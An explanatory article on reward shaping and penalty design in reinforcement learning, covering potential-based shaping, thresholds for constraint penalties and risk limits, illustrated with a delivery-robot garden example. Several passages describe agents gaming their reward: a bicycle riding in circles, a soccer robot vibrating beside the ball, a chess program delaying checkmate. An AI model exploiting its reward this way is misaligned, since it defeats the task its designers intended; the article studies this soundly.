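# Penalising constraint violations through the reward in reinforcement learning, and the access this requires

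## What is reward shaping, and when does it change what an agent learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated street or a warehouse floor, and receives a number called the reward after every action. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In reward shaping, the designer adds a term to the reward, either to help the agent learn faster or to stop it from doing something that the original reward makes worthwhile, such as running a red light to save time. Some terms provably don't change which behaviour earns the most reward. This makes them safe for speeding up learning, but it also means they can't stop the agent from learning to run the red light if the original reward favours it.

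### The training loop

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The learning algorithm uses this record to update the agent. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with a reward that arrives t steps later multiplied by γ^t. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return.

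Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a front door on the far side of a flower bed. It earns 10 on arrival and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting (γ = 1). Going straight across takes 2 steps, one into the bed and one out of it, for a return of 10 − 2 = 8. The gravel path round the side takes 4 steps, for a return of 6. If the learning algorithm works perfectly, the robot will learn to trample the flowers, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

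Many algorithms reach a policy by way of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For a fully trained robot at the starting point, stepping into the bed has a Q-value of 8 and stepping onto the path has a Q-value of 6, so it steps into the bed. An untrained robot has only guesses. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, each step corrects one guess:

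Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward just received and s′ the next state. The maximum is over the actions available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. In this example, every Q-value starts at 0 and α is one half. On the first crossing, the step into the bed gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 0, so its Q-value drops to −0.5. The step to the door gives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, so its Q-value rises to 4.5. On the second crossing, the target for the first step includes the second step's Q-value, so it is −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and the first step's Q-value moves halfway there, from −0.5 to 1.5. With enough crossings, the two Q-values settle at 8 and 9.

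Each time the robot reaches the door, credit for the delivery spreads back about one more step. This works when the door is 2 steps away, but at 200 steps the robot would need many visits, and it would first have to find the door by chance.

### One name for two practices

In symbols, shaping replaces the reward function R with R′ = R + F, where F is the designer's term. The update rule keeps its form, with r + F in the place of r. (Whether the designer can get at r at all is a separate matter, and in several real settings the answer is no.)

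The word "shaping" comes from animal psychology. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) traces it to B. F. Skinner, who found that to train a rat to push a lever he had to reward any movement towards the lever. A rat that gets nothing until it pushes the lever may never push it. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers, whose trainer rewards it for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. In this tradition, the extra rewards are meant only to help the animal learn the original task, so once the dog brings the slippers, the trainer does not want it to keep visiting the closet for its own sake.

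But the term also covers changes made by designers who disagree with the task as the reward defines it. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* defines shaping as adding to or subtracting from the task's own rewards to "encourage or discourage behaviors". Such penalties are common in research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 papers and identified reward shaping with high confidence in 13 of them. Its examples include negative rewards for drifting from the centre of the lane, changing lanes and overlapping the lane of oncoming traffic.

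To penalise the robot for trampling flowers, a designer needs a cost signal c, which is separate from the reward and indicates whether a step violated the constraint. In the garden, c is 1 when the robot steps into the bed and 0 otherwise. The designer then picks a weight λ and sets F = −λc, which is called a reward penalty. Crossing the bed now gives a return of 8 − λ, while going round on the gravel path still gives 6, so the gravel path is the better route whenever λ is above 2.

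Scaffolding works if the agent learns the same policy it would have learned from the original reward, but sooner, whereas a penalty works if the agent learns a different policy.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known accident with scaffolding concerns a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to keep a bicycle upright and also steer it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their own diagnosis, which is that the reward function was in fact paying for this. On each lap the bicycle spent part of the circle heading towards the goal, which earned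 the bonus, and the rest heading away, which cost nothing. (The story has drifted in retelling. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, have the bicycle riding small circles and collecting reward for moving near the goal.)

Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of squares. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100. To help the agent, the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, so a step right now gives +2 and a step left still gives −1. Going right and then left therefore gives +1 and returns the agent to where it started. Without discounting, repeating this loop forever gives more total reward than reaching the goal.

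More training does not stop the agent from circling, because the agent is learning to collect the reward it is given. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed this on a 20-by-20 grid with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The goal gave a positive reward and all other moves gave none, but the designers added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Episodes ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus got worse as training went on, because it had found a loop that kept earning the bonus. The advice behind the bonus was sound, since every move right or down brings the agent closer to the goal.

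Harutyunyan and colleagues also gave a pole-balancing agent a similar bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. The careless term did much less damage there, because the task is to keep going for as long as possible and collecting the bonus forever does not distract the agent from it. The bonus still had a flaw, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would never collect it. Whether a given F does harm therefore depends on the task.

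Forbes and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a soccer-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the hypothetical example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. Capturing eight pawns, two bishops and a queen earns 1.7, more than the reward for winning, so the program can earn more by delaying checkmate while there are still pieces to take.

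### Potential-based shaping

The designer can fix the row of squares by subtracting as much reward for each step to the left as they add for each step to the right. A lap then earns +3 − 3 = 0 from the shaping term, and its two steps still reduce the total reward, so circling is a loss. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) turns this fix into a general method and proves a theorem about it.

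The recipe starts with a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number. One can think of it as height on a map. The shaping term for a move from s to s′ is the change in height, with the discount factor on the new state:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Now add up this term along a route of three steps, discounting each step as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

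The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the total for a route of T steps as γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the process runs for ever, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so every route from a given start gains or loses the same amount.

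When episodes end, the discounted potential of the final state remains in the return and can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample in which the agent chooses between two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the state before them has potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in fixes the problem.

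This matters even for the robot, which has only one door to reach. With γ = 0.9, the short and long routes return about 7.1 and 3.9. If the door has a potential of −30 and every other state has 0, they return about −17.2 and −15.8. The longer route now ranks higher because it delays the penalty for reaching the door and so discounts it more. Pacing up and down forever returns −10, which beats both routes. Setting the door's potential to zero prevents these changes in ranking.

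If γ is 1 again and Φ is minus the number of steps left on the quickest route to the door, the start has potential −2, the bed −1, the three squares of gravel −3, −2 and −1, and the door 0. Shaping adds 1 to each of the two steps of crossing, for a total of 2. On the path, it subtracts 1 from the first step, which leads away from the door, and adds 1 to each of the other three, also for a total of 2. The returns rise from 8 and 6 to 10 and 8, so crossing is still ahead by 2. But the first step now brings −2 onto the gravel and 0 into the bed, so the robot no longer has to reach the door to find out which way is shorter.

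What Ng and colleagues proved has two halves. The first is that the form is sufficient. For any MDP and any potential (zero at the end state, where there is one), every policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under R, and the other way round. The designer does not need to know the transition probabilities, and the potential may be as silly as one likes. The proof is short. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, and the result is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. Hence

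Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*_original(s, a) − Φ(s)

In each state, shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that this shift is the same for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

The other half says that the form is necessary, and here the wording matters. It does not mean that every other F changes the best policy in every task. A penalty of 1.5 for the flower bed is not potential-based, yet it changes nothing in this garden: crossing returns 6.5 and going round returns 6. What Ng and colleagues showed is that any other additive term may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes something further about the MDP. Shorten the gravel path to 3 steps, for a return of 7, and the same penalty of 1.5 sends the robot round. Only potential-based terms are safe in all gardens at once. (Multiplying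 the whole reward by a positive constant is also safe, but that adds nothing.)

Jenner and colleagues later proved that a designer who knows only which moves are impossible, for example that a robot cannot teleport, still has to use potentials to guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. This holds as long as the agent could in principle control which of the possible next states it reaches. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task. That set is larger and includes the harmless penalty of 1.5, but determining what it contains requires knowledge of the task that the 1999 theorem does not need.

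Potential-based shaping isn't guaranteed to speed up learning. Ng and colleagues tested it on grids, including one where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the agent learned faster with potentials that estimated the remaining return. But a bad potential can slow learning down. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, stress that scale matters too, since even a sensible heuristic may make no difference if its weight is too small and may distract the learner if its weight is too large. The agent still reaches the optimal policy eventually, but it may take longer.

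*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates throughout training, and under the usual rules for picking actions they also behave identically. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is, which experience overwrites. A good guess can save a lot of time, because an agent that starts with pessimistic values may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal.

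### Why a harmless term cannot forbid anything

Suppose the garden's owner has read about the bicycle and insists on a shaping term with a guarantee. The owner could give the flower bed a low potential, say −5, and everything else 0. When the robot steps into the bed, it receives −5 on top of its usual −1. When it steps out at the door, the shaping term is 0 − (−5) = +5, which cancels the earlier −5, so crossing still returns 8.

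Lowering the potential only makes both the fine and the refund larger. A robot with this term might stay off the flowers early in training, before it has learned about the refund, but this would only delay crossing. The theorem guarantees that any potential-based term preserves what the original reward favours, so if that is crossing, the robot will eventually cross. The term doesn't even narrow the gap, because it shifts all Q-values in a state equally, and crossing still leads by 2. Researchers have since extended potentials to depend on time or on the agent's action, but these extensions aim to keep the same guarantee, and where they succeed they have the same limit.

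A reward penalty works because the robot never gets the money back.

| Shaping term | Return across the bed | Return round the bed | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | Across |
| Potential: minus the steps left | 10 | 8 | Across |
| Potential: −5 on the bed, 0 elsewhere | 8 | 6 | Across |
| Penalty of 1.5 for entering the bed | 6.5 | 6 | Across |
| Penalty of 3 for entering the bed | 5 | 6 | Round |

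In Wiewiora's terms, no choice of starting Q-values can imitate the penalty of 3, because the penalty is part of r on every visit to the bed. As the robot keeps crossing, its Q-value for crossing settles at 5. For the same reason, a penalty has to stay in place throughout training. Forbes and colleagues describe a method that preserves the original optimal policy by fading an arbitrary shaping term to zero during training. This works well for shaping that is only meant to help the agent learn, but if a penalty is faded out, the last stretch of training uses the original reward, which still favours crossing the flower bed.

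Modern reward functions often mix differences of potentials with plain rewards and penalties, and telling them apart takes some care. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the term for following a guideline depends on how much the distance to the target has changed since the previous time step. Apart from the discount factor, this is a difference of potentials, so a lap that returns to its starting point earns nothing, which avoids the circling problem of 1998. The reward also includes plain penalties, among them one with a weight of 3 on the squared excess of forward speed over 2.5 metres per second. *CycleRL* (2026) gives a constant bonus for every time step the bicycle stays upright, adds rewards for holding the commanded speed and heading, and subtracts penalties for large or jerky control actions. The upright bonus alone would reward circling as much as making progress,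 so the heading term presumably does much to discourage circling.

Current driving research uses penalties in almost exactly the form −λc. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a simulated car earns 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches. A collision with another vehicle subtracts C(1 + 0.1v) from the reward, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the cost signal c, which measures how bad the violation was, and C corresponds to λ. When C is 1, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 2, the reward for eight waypoints. Crossing a red light subtracts another random weight between 0 and 1. When that weight is close to zero, running the light barely reduces the reward.

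A penalty changes the task on purpose, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply, and the penalty may also change the task in ways the designer did not intend. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a reward for staying near the centre of the lane and the existing safety rewards, each sensible alone, can together produce a car that crawls behind a slow vehicle indefinitely. The survey repeats old advice from Stuart Russell (a co-author of the 1999 theorem) and Peter Norvig to reward what one wants to happen in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should achieve it.

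In the garden, for example, a penalty of 3 for entering the flower bed makes the robot go round it. If the owner instead gives the robot a reward of 3 for every step on the gravel, it still keeps off the flowers. But each step on the gravel now earns a net reward of 2, and reaching the door ends the episode, so the robot paces up and down the path and never delivers the parcel.

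## How large must a penalty be to rule a behaviour out?

In the garden, a penalty of just over 2 keeps the delivery robot off the flowers, because crossing the bed saves 2 steps and the robot receives the penalty on every crossing. A row of stones along the edge of the bed would give the robot another route. It takes 2 steps, the same as crossing the bed, but on 1 trip in 100 the robot slips into the flowers. A slip doesn't delay the robot or stop it delivering the parcel. With a penalty of λ, the stones return 8 − 0.01λ on average and the gravel path returns 6, so the robot takes the gravel only if λ is above 200. A penalty of 3 is enough to stop the robot walking straight through the bed, but it lowers the average return of the stones only from 8 to 7.97, so the robot still takes them.

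So the penalty has to exceed the gain from taking the risk divided by the probability of incurring the penalty. If the robot slipped on 1 trip in 10,000, the threshold would be 20,000. If it slipped on 1 in 100 but the stones saved 6 steps, the threshold would be 600. Violations are hardest to deter this way when they are rare and the gain from risking them is large.

The same reasoning covers whole policies. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π before any penalty, N(π) the expected number of violations it commits (discounted in the same way as the reward), and J_safe the best return available to a policy that never violates the constraint. The penalty makes π worse than the best safe policy when

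λ > [J(π) − J_safe] / N(π)

To rule out all violations, λ must exceed the largest value of this ratio over all policies that commit violations. An environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, and one of them is always optimal. The ratio therefore has a largest value, and some finite penalty is enough, as long as a policy with no violations exists.

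Checking every policy to find that value is impractical, since a grid of 100 squares with 4 moves per square has about 10^60 deterministic policies. Researchers have instead looked for bounds that depend on a few coarse facts about the environment.

### A formula for the threshold

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives such a bound for deterministic environments. It starts from a failure set, the states that the agent must never enter. Avoiding these states one step at a time isn't enough, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but no driver can stop it in time. Its state is therefore outside the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

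The theorem concerns a penalty λ for entering the failure set. It assumes that an agent outside the kernel fails within some fixed number of steps, T. Any penalty above the following threshold then makes every optimal policy safe:

p* = [ R_U (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

- R_U is the highest reward available in a single step outside the kernel. The fraction next to it adds up T + 1 such rewards with discounting, so the product is the most that a doomed agent could collect before the end.
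- R_out is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for any action that does. Their difference allows for a reward on the very step that takes the agent out.
- V_min is the worst position that a safe agent can be in. For each state in the kernel, take the best return that a safe policy can get from there, and then take the lowest of these.
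- The division by γ^T is there because the agent may not pay the penalty until T steps after leaving the kernel, by which time discounting has shrunk it.

The formula comes from comparing two bounds on the return of an agent at the edge of the kernel. If the agent stays inside, it gets at least R_in + γV_min. If it leaves, it gets at most R_out, plus γ times the rewards on the way to failure less the discounted penalty. Requiring the second bound to be smaller than the first and solving for λ gives p*.

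Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and γ is 0.9. If failure follows within 5 steps, the rewards collected up to failure come to at most 4.69, and the step out of the kernel adds 1.11. Dividing their sum, 5.80, by 0.9^5, which is about 0.59, gives a threshold of about 10. If failure can take 20 steps, the sum rises only to 10.02, but 0.9^20 is about 0.12, so the threshold rises to about 82, mostly because the penalty is discounted over a longer delay.

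The delay matters even more to a short-sighted agent, as the same calculation shows for other discount factors:

| Discount factor γ | p* if failure follows within 5 steps | p* if failure follows within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127 | about 4.2 million |
| 0.9 | about 10 | about 82 |
| 0.99 | about 7 | about 24 |

Raising γ does not always lower the threshold, though. If an agent in a bad but safe state receives a reward of −1 at every step forever, V_min is −10 at γ = 0.9 and −100 at γ = 0.99. With T = 20, the V_min term alone adds about 82 to the threshold at γ = 0.9 and about 122 at γ = 0.99.

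*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) reaches nearly the same answer from a different set-up, in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays in it and receives −C on every step from then on. The proof again compares the best unsafe outcome with the worst safe one. For the two cases at γ = 0.9, with steps counted as above, the required penalties have total discounted values of 8.8 and 81.4. The thresholds from Massiani and colleagues are 1 higher, at 9.8 and 82.4 to one decimal place, because their formula still allows a reward of 1 on the step at which the agent fails.

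### What raises the threshold

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect of delay with a robot on a shelf. In continuous time, the robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, gains 1 per unit of time while falling off it, and gets 0 once it reaches the far end. This perversely rewards the robot for falling, and the only penalty comes when it hits the ground and breaks. In this example p* is exact. With the shelf length, speed and discounting that they plot, the penalty must be above about 4.4 to keep the robot on the shelf when the fall lasts one unit of time, and above about 39 when it lasts three.

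A longer fall is no better for the robot's owner, but it lets the robot collect more reward before the crash and discount the crash more heavily. They advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain. Here, that means penalising the robot for going over the edge, so that the length of the fall no longer matters. The designer has to know when failure becomes certain, which is easy to tell for a robot on a shelf and much harder for a walking robot that is starting to lose its balance.

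The task reward matters too. In a second example, a satellite has to hold its distance from a planet at 10 units, and it fails if the distance drops to 1 or reaches 15. Massiani and colleagues solved this problem exactly on a fine grid, with γ = 0.6, for several rewards:

- When the satellite received 1 for being at rest at the target and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. A satellite on its way to failure had nothing to gain.
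- When it received 1 for being within 1 unit of the target distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. This reward also pays a satellite that is hurtling through the target zone too fast to stop.
- When it lost 1 for moving fast and a further amount for using its thruster, the penalty had to be 136. Some safe states now had lower values than doomed ones, because a satellite that saves itself may have to move fast and burn fuel to do it, while failure puts an end to the costs.

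Designers often use rewards like the last two because an agent learns faster when it gets feedback at every step. Neither reward involves more than about 2 points per step, yet each needs a penalty above 100. A potential-based term would also give the agent this feedback, but it would not change the smallest sufficient penalty.

The formula gives a sufficient condition, so a smaller penalty may also work. A designer rarely knows the kernel, T or V_min well enough to compute p*. The bound on T can also fail in smooth physical models. A pole tipped just past the point of recovery may take arbitrarily long to fall, and then no single T covers all the doomed states. The satellite's continuous equations have this problem, but the grid version doesn't, because it has finitely many states.

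Above p*, the size of the penalty makes no difference in theory. The best policy never incurs it, so it earns the same reward as the best safe policy, whether λ is 100 or 100 million. This assumes that the environment is deterministic.

### When chance is involved

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a working paper on runtime controls for AI agents that use software tools, argues that finite penalties cannot in general replace hard constraints. The argument rests on a small example. A safe action pays 0. A risky action pays G with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it violates the constraint and costs M. The agent takes the risk whenever

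ε < G / (G + M)

For any finite M the designer picks, a small enough ε satisfies this, and the agent that maximises reward then eventually violates the constraint.

This is consistent with the theorem that some finite penalty always works, because in the theorem the designer picks a penalty to suit a given environment, whereas in the example the designer picks M before the environment is fixed. With G = 2 and ε fixed at 0.01, any M above 198 is enough. (The robot on the stones needs 200 because it saves its 2 steps even when it slips.) But if the real probability is 0.001, a penalty of 198 leaves the risky action with an expected reward of 1.8.

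Besanson also makes the stronger claim that in some settings no finite penalty works. The example doesn't establish this, because ε is a fixed number in any one setting. The stronger claim can be true when the agent can vary its level of risk continuously. Suppose the robot can walk as close to the flowers as it likes, and accepting a slip probability of ε gains it a reward of √ε. Under a penalty λ, its best choice is ε = 1/(4λ²). A penalty of 10 reduces the probability to 1 in 400 and a penalty of 100 reduces it to 1 in 40,000, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

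Someone who sets a penalty usually doesn't know how likely the violation is, and a penalty that works when the probability is 1 in 100 can fail when it is 1 in 1,000.

A penalty can now also be too large. Suppose the robot can slip on the gravel too, on 1 trip in 1,000, and that it can stay at home for a return of 0. The gravel then has an expected return of 6 − 0.001λ. It beats the stones when λ is above about 222, but when λ is above 6,000 the robot does best by staying at home and delivering nothing. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to do this kind of damage whenever no policy can be certain of avoiding failure. They suggest that the designer then set a limit on the risk.

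### Why a penalty cannot hold an agent to a risk limit

In the garden where the gravel is perfectly safe, the owner might accept one slip in 200 deliveries. The robot would then earn the most within this limit by taking the stones on half its trips, chosen at random, for an average return of 7 before any penalty. No penalty reliably produces this behaviour. If the penalty is below 200, the robot always takes the stones, and above 200 it never does. At exactly 200, both routes and every mixture of them return 6, so the reward does not favour an even split.

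Massiani and colleagues make the point with an even smaller environment. An agent can stay where it is, for nothing, or move to a failure state, which brings a reward of 1 and then, one step later, the penalty. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on the discounted risk is 0.01. If θ is the probability that the agent moves, the risk is 0.1θ, so the best policy within the limit has θ = 0.1. With a penalty p, the agent's return is

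0.1 × θ × (1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the agent does best with θ = 1 and always fails. If p is above 10, it does best with θ = 0 and never fails. At p = 10 the bracket is zero, so every θ gives a return of zero and every policy is optimal, including the one that always fails.

This is easy to miss because of a well-known result called strong duality. It guarantees that for some penalty, here 10, the best policy within the limit is also optimal for the penalised reward. But policies that break the limit can also be optimal at that penalty. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because a penalty above the threshold makes every violation strictly worse than staying safe.

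A designer can get round the problem by changing what the agent observes. Jiang, Mai and colleagues add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalise only the trajectories that break the constraint. In the garden, an owner who accepts two tramplings a week would give the robot a counter and penalise it for the third. The robot needs the counter to tell whether another trampling would exceed the budget. Exceeding the budget then counts as reaching a failure state, which a large enough penalty can deter.

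### The Minmax penalty

The deterministic formula needs facts about one particular task. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines a penalty that works for any task reward within a given range and also allows for random outcomes. This Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes the optimal policies safe for all those rewards. A policy is "safe" if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, so the definition still makes sense when some risk is unavoidable. It applies to tasks in which reaching an unsafe state ends the episode.

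In their motivating example, an agent walks along a short chain of states. They solved it for a range of penalties and recorded how often the optimal policy failed and how long the agent took to learn it. Too small a penalty could leave the optimal policy unsafe, while too large a penalty could slow learning. The aim is therefore a penalty large enough to make the optimal policy safe, but not much larger.

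Their bound replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with

(R_min − R_max) × D / C

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. D is the diameter of the environment, which is the longest expected time to finish an episode under any policy that is certain to finish it. C is the controllability, the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of a safe ending. It measures how much influence the agent has over its own safety. The product (R_max − R_min) × D is the most task reward that an agent could gain by switching policies. Dividing this product by C is the same step as dividing the robot's gain by its slip probability.

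If a slip into the flowers ends the robot's trip, the task rewards run from −1 for an ordinary step to 9 for the step that reaches the door. The slowest route takes 4 steps, so D is 4. The smallest change in safety comes from choosing between the stones and the gravel, so C is 0.01. The formula gives −10 × 4 / 0.01 = −4,000. For the garden's actual reward, −193 would be enough, because the stones then return 0.99 × 8 − 1.93 = 5.99. The formula's penalty is about twenty times as large because it must also work for every other reward in the range.

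Any reward below this value makes the optimal policy safe for every task, provided the range of task rewards includes zero. If every step has a reward of −1, for example, R_min − R_max is zero and the formula requires no further penalty, but an agent that loses reward at every step may well prefer a quick, unsafe ending. A reward above the value can also make the optimal policy safe for some tasks. In the garden, the robot already keeps to the gravel at −500, well above −4,000, and a task reward that happens to favour the safe route would need no penalty at all. An earlier version of the theorem wrongly presented the value as a strict boundary, above which the optimal policy would be unsafe for every task.

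In the 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues drop the strict boundary. They prove that the Minmax penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound, and that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. The quantities D and C are easier to estimate and can be learned by evaluating policies.

Their practical algorithm sets the penalty from the agent's value estimates, without computing D or C. The agent records the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, and whenever it enters an unsafe state, it receives the lowest minus the highest in place of the environment's reward. The idea is that the gap between these values already reflects both the size of the rewards and how long the agent can go on collecting them. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this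 rule alone. The method works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the probability that an agent would slip in a gridworld with lava. Without slips, a fairly small learned penalty was enough for the agent to reach the goal consistently. As the slip probability rose to 0.5, the learned penalty grew and the agent switched from the short route to a longer one, further from the lava. It still failed more often than it did without slips, because it started right beside the lava. They also tested the rule in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach goals among hazards, using a version of the task in which a collision ends the episode. With the learned penalty, the standard algorithm failed far less often and still learned to reach the goal. Its returns were lower, partly because the task rewards the robot for every move towards the goal,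 even a dangerous one.

These results show that the rule can work when failures are fairly common. When failures are rare, it can set the penalty much too low, because the spread of the values isn't divided by C. In the garden, the values of the states differ by at most about 10. A reward of −10 for slipping leaves the stones with a return of 7.82, still well above the gravel's, so the robot keeps using them.

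### Agents that keep some randomness

So far, the robot has always taken the best action it knows, but many current algorithms train agents that don't always do so. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the agent gets a bonus based on the entropy of its policy, which measures how random its choices are. A weight α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's Q-value, including later bonuses.

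An exponential is never zero, so no finite penalty can stop such an agent from sometimes choosing a forbidden action. In the original garden, with only the bed and the gravel and the bonus applied to the first choice alone, a penalty of 3 gives Q-values of 5 for the bed and 6 for the gravel. At α = 1, the robot then walks through the flowers on 27% of its trips. To bring this down to 1%, the owner has to raise the penalty to 6.6, or to 11.2 if α = 2.

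Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) extended the deterministic theorem to these agents in *Viability of Future Actions*. They call a policy δ-safe if, in every state from which failure is avoidable, it gives each action that would make failure unavoidable a probability of at most δ. For any δ above zero, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy is δ-safe and as close as one likes to the best policy that never takes such an action. A large enough penalty also makes the most likely action in each of these states safe. This matters because developers often switch off the randomness after training, so the agent always takes its most likely action.

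The penalty has to grow with the temperature α. In a small gridworld with a cliff, any fixed penalty stopped working once the temperature was high enough, because the bonus for randomness outweighed it. Ending the episode at a failure helps a little, because the agent loses the bonuses it would have collected later. This loss acts as an extra penalty that grows automatically with α.

Randomness during training also helps by teaching an agent to keep its distance from a cliff. Fewer actions are safe near the edge, so an agent that has to avoid falling can't vary its choices as much there and earns a smaller bonus. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum with a reward for leaning to 40 degrees, further than its motor could hold it, and a penalty of 90 for falling to 90 degrees. At higher temperatures it learned to stay closer to upright. They then had the trained agents take their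 most likely action, but added random noise of up to half the motor's maximum to each action. Agents trained at a temperature of α = 0.1 stayed up in 16% of episodes on average, and those trained at α = 1 stayed up in all of them. In a similar test with a hopping robot, some agents trained at high temperatures stood still because hopping was too risky to be worth it.

### Why an enormous penalty makes learning harder

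A larger penalty than necessary is harmless in theory, but the theory describes only the policy that is best once learning has finished. The agent still has to find that policy by trial and error, so the theory alone does not justify choosing a huge penalty when the right size is unknown.

The robot can't see the slip probability, and it learns about the penalty only by slipping. There is a 37% chance that it makes 100 trips over the stones without slipping, and until it slips, the stones look like the best route. With λ = 400, the stones return 4 on average and the gravel returns 6, but individual trips over the stones return either 8 or −392. The robot needs about 1,600 trips over the stones, including about 16 slips, to estimate their average return precisely enough to show the difference (a standard error of half the gap). With λ = 201, barely above the threshold, it would need about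 16 million trips. Some margin above the threshold therefore helps. But raising λ to 4,000 only reduces the number to about 440, and no penalty brings it below about 400, because slips are so rare.

The benefit of a larger penalty levels off, but the drawbacks keep growing. Most agents today use a neural network to estimate the value of each action in each state, and correcting one estimate also changes others. If the network's errors are around 1% of the largest number it has to represent, a penalty of 4,000 puts its estimates off by about 40, while the choice between crossing the bed and going round it depended on a difference of 2. A single slip onto the bed can also lower the estimates for the safe gravel squares next to it.

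The proof in *Safe Value Functions* doesn't cover agents that use neural networks, because it relies on the values inside the viability kernel being independent of the values outside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety for these agents.

A large penalty can also stop the agent from exploring. An untrained agent acts mostly at random, so it often violates constraints that a trained agent could easily respect. Suppose that random steps take the robot into the flowers on 1 gravel trip in 20. With λ = 200, the gravel path then returns an average of 6 − 10 = −4 during training. Some algorithms include these random steps when they evaluate the agent's behaviour, so they rate the gravel path below staying at home, which returns 0. Once the robot has learned to stay at home, it gets little of the practice that would have made the gravel path safe.

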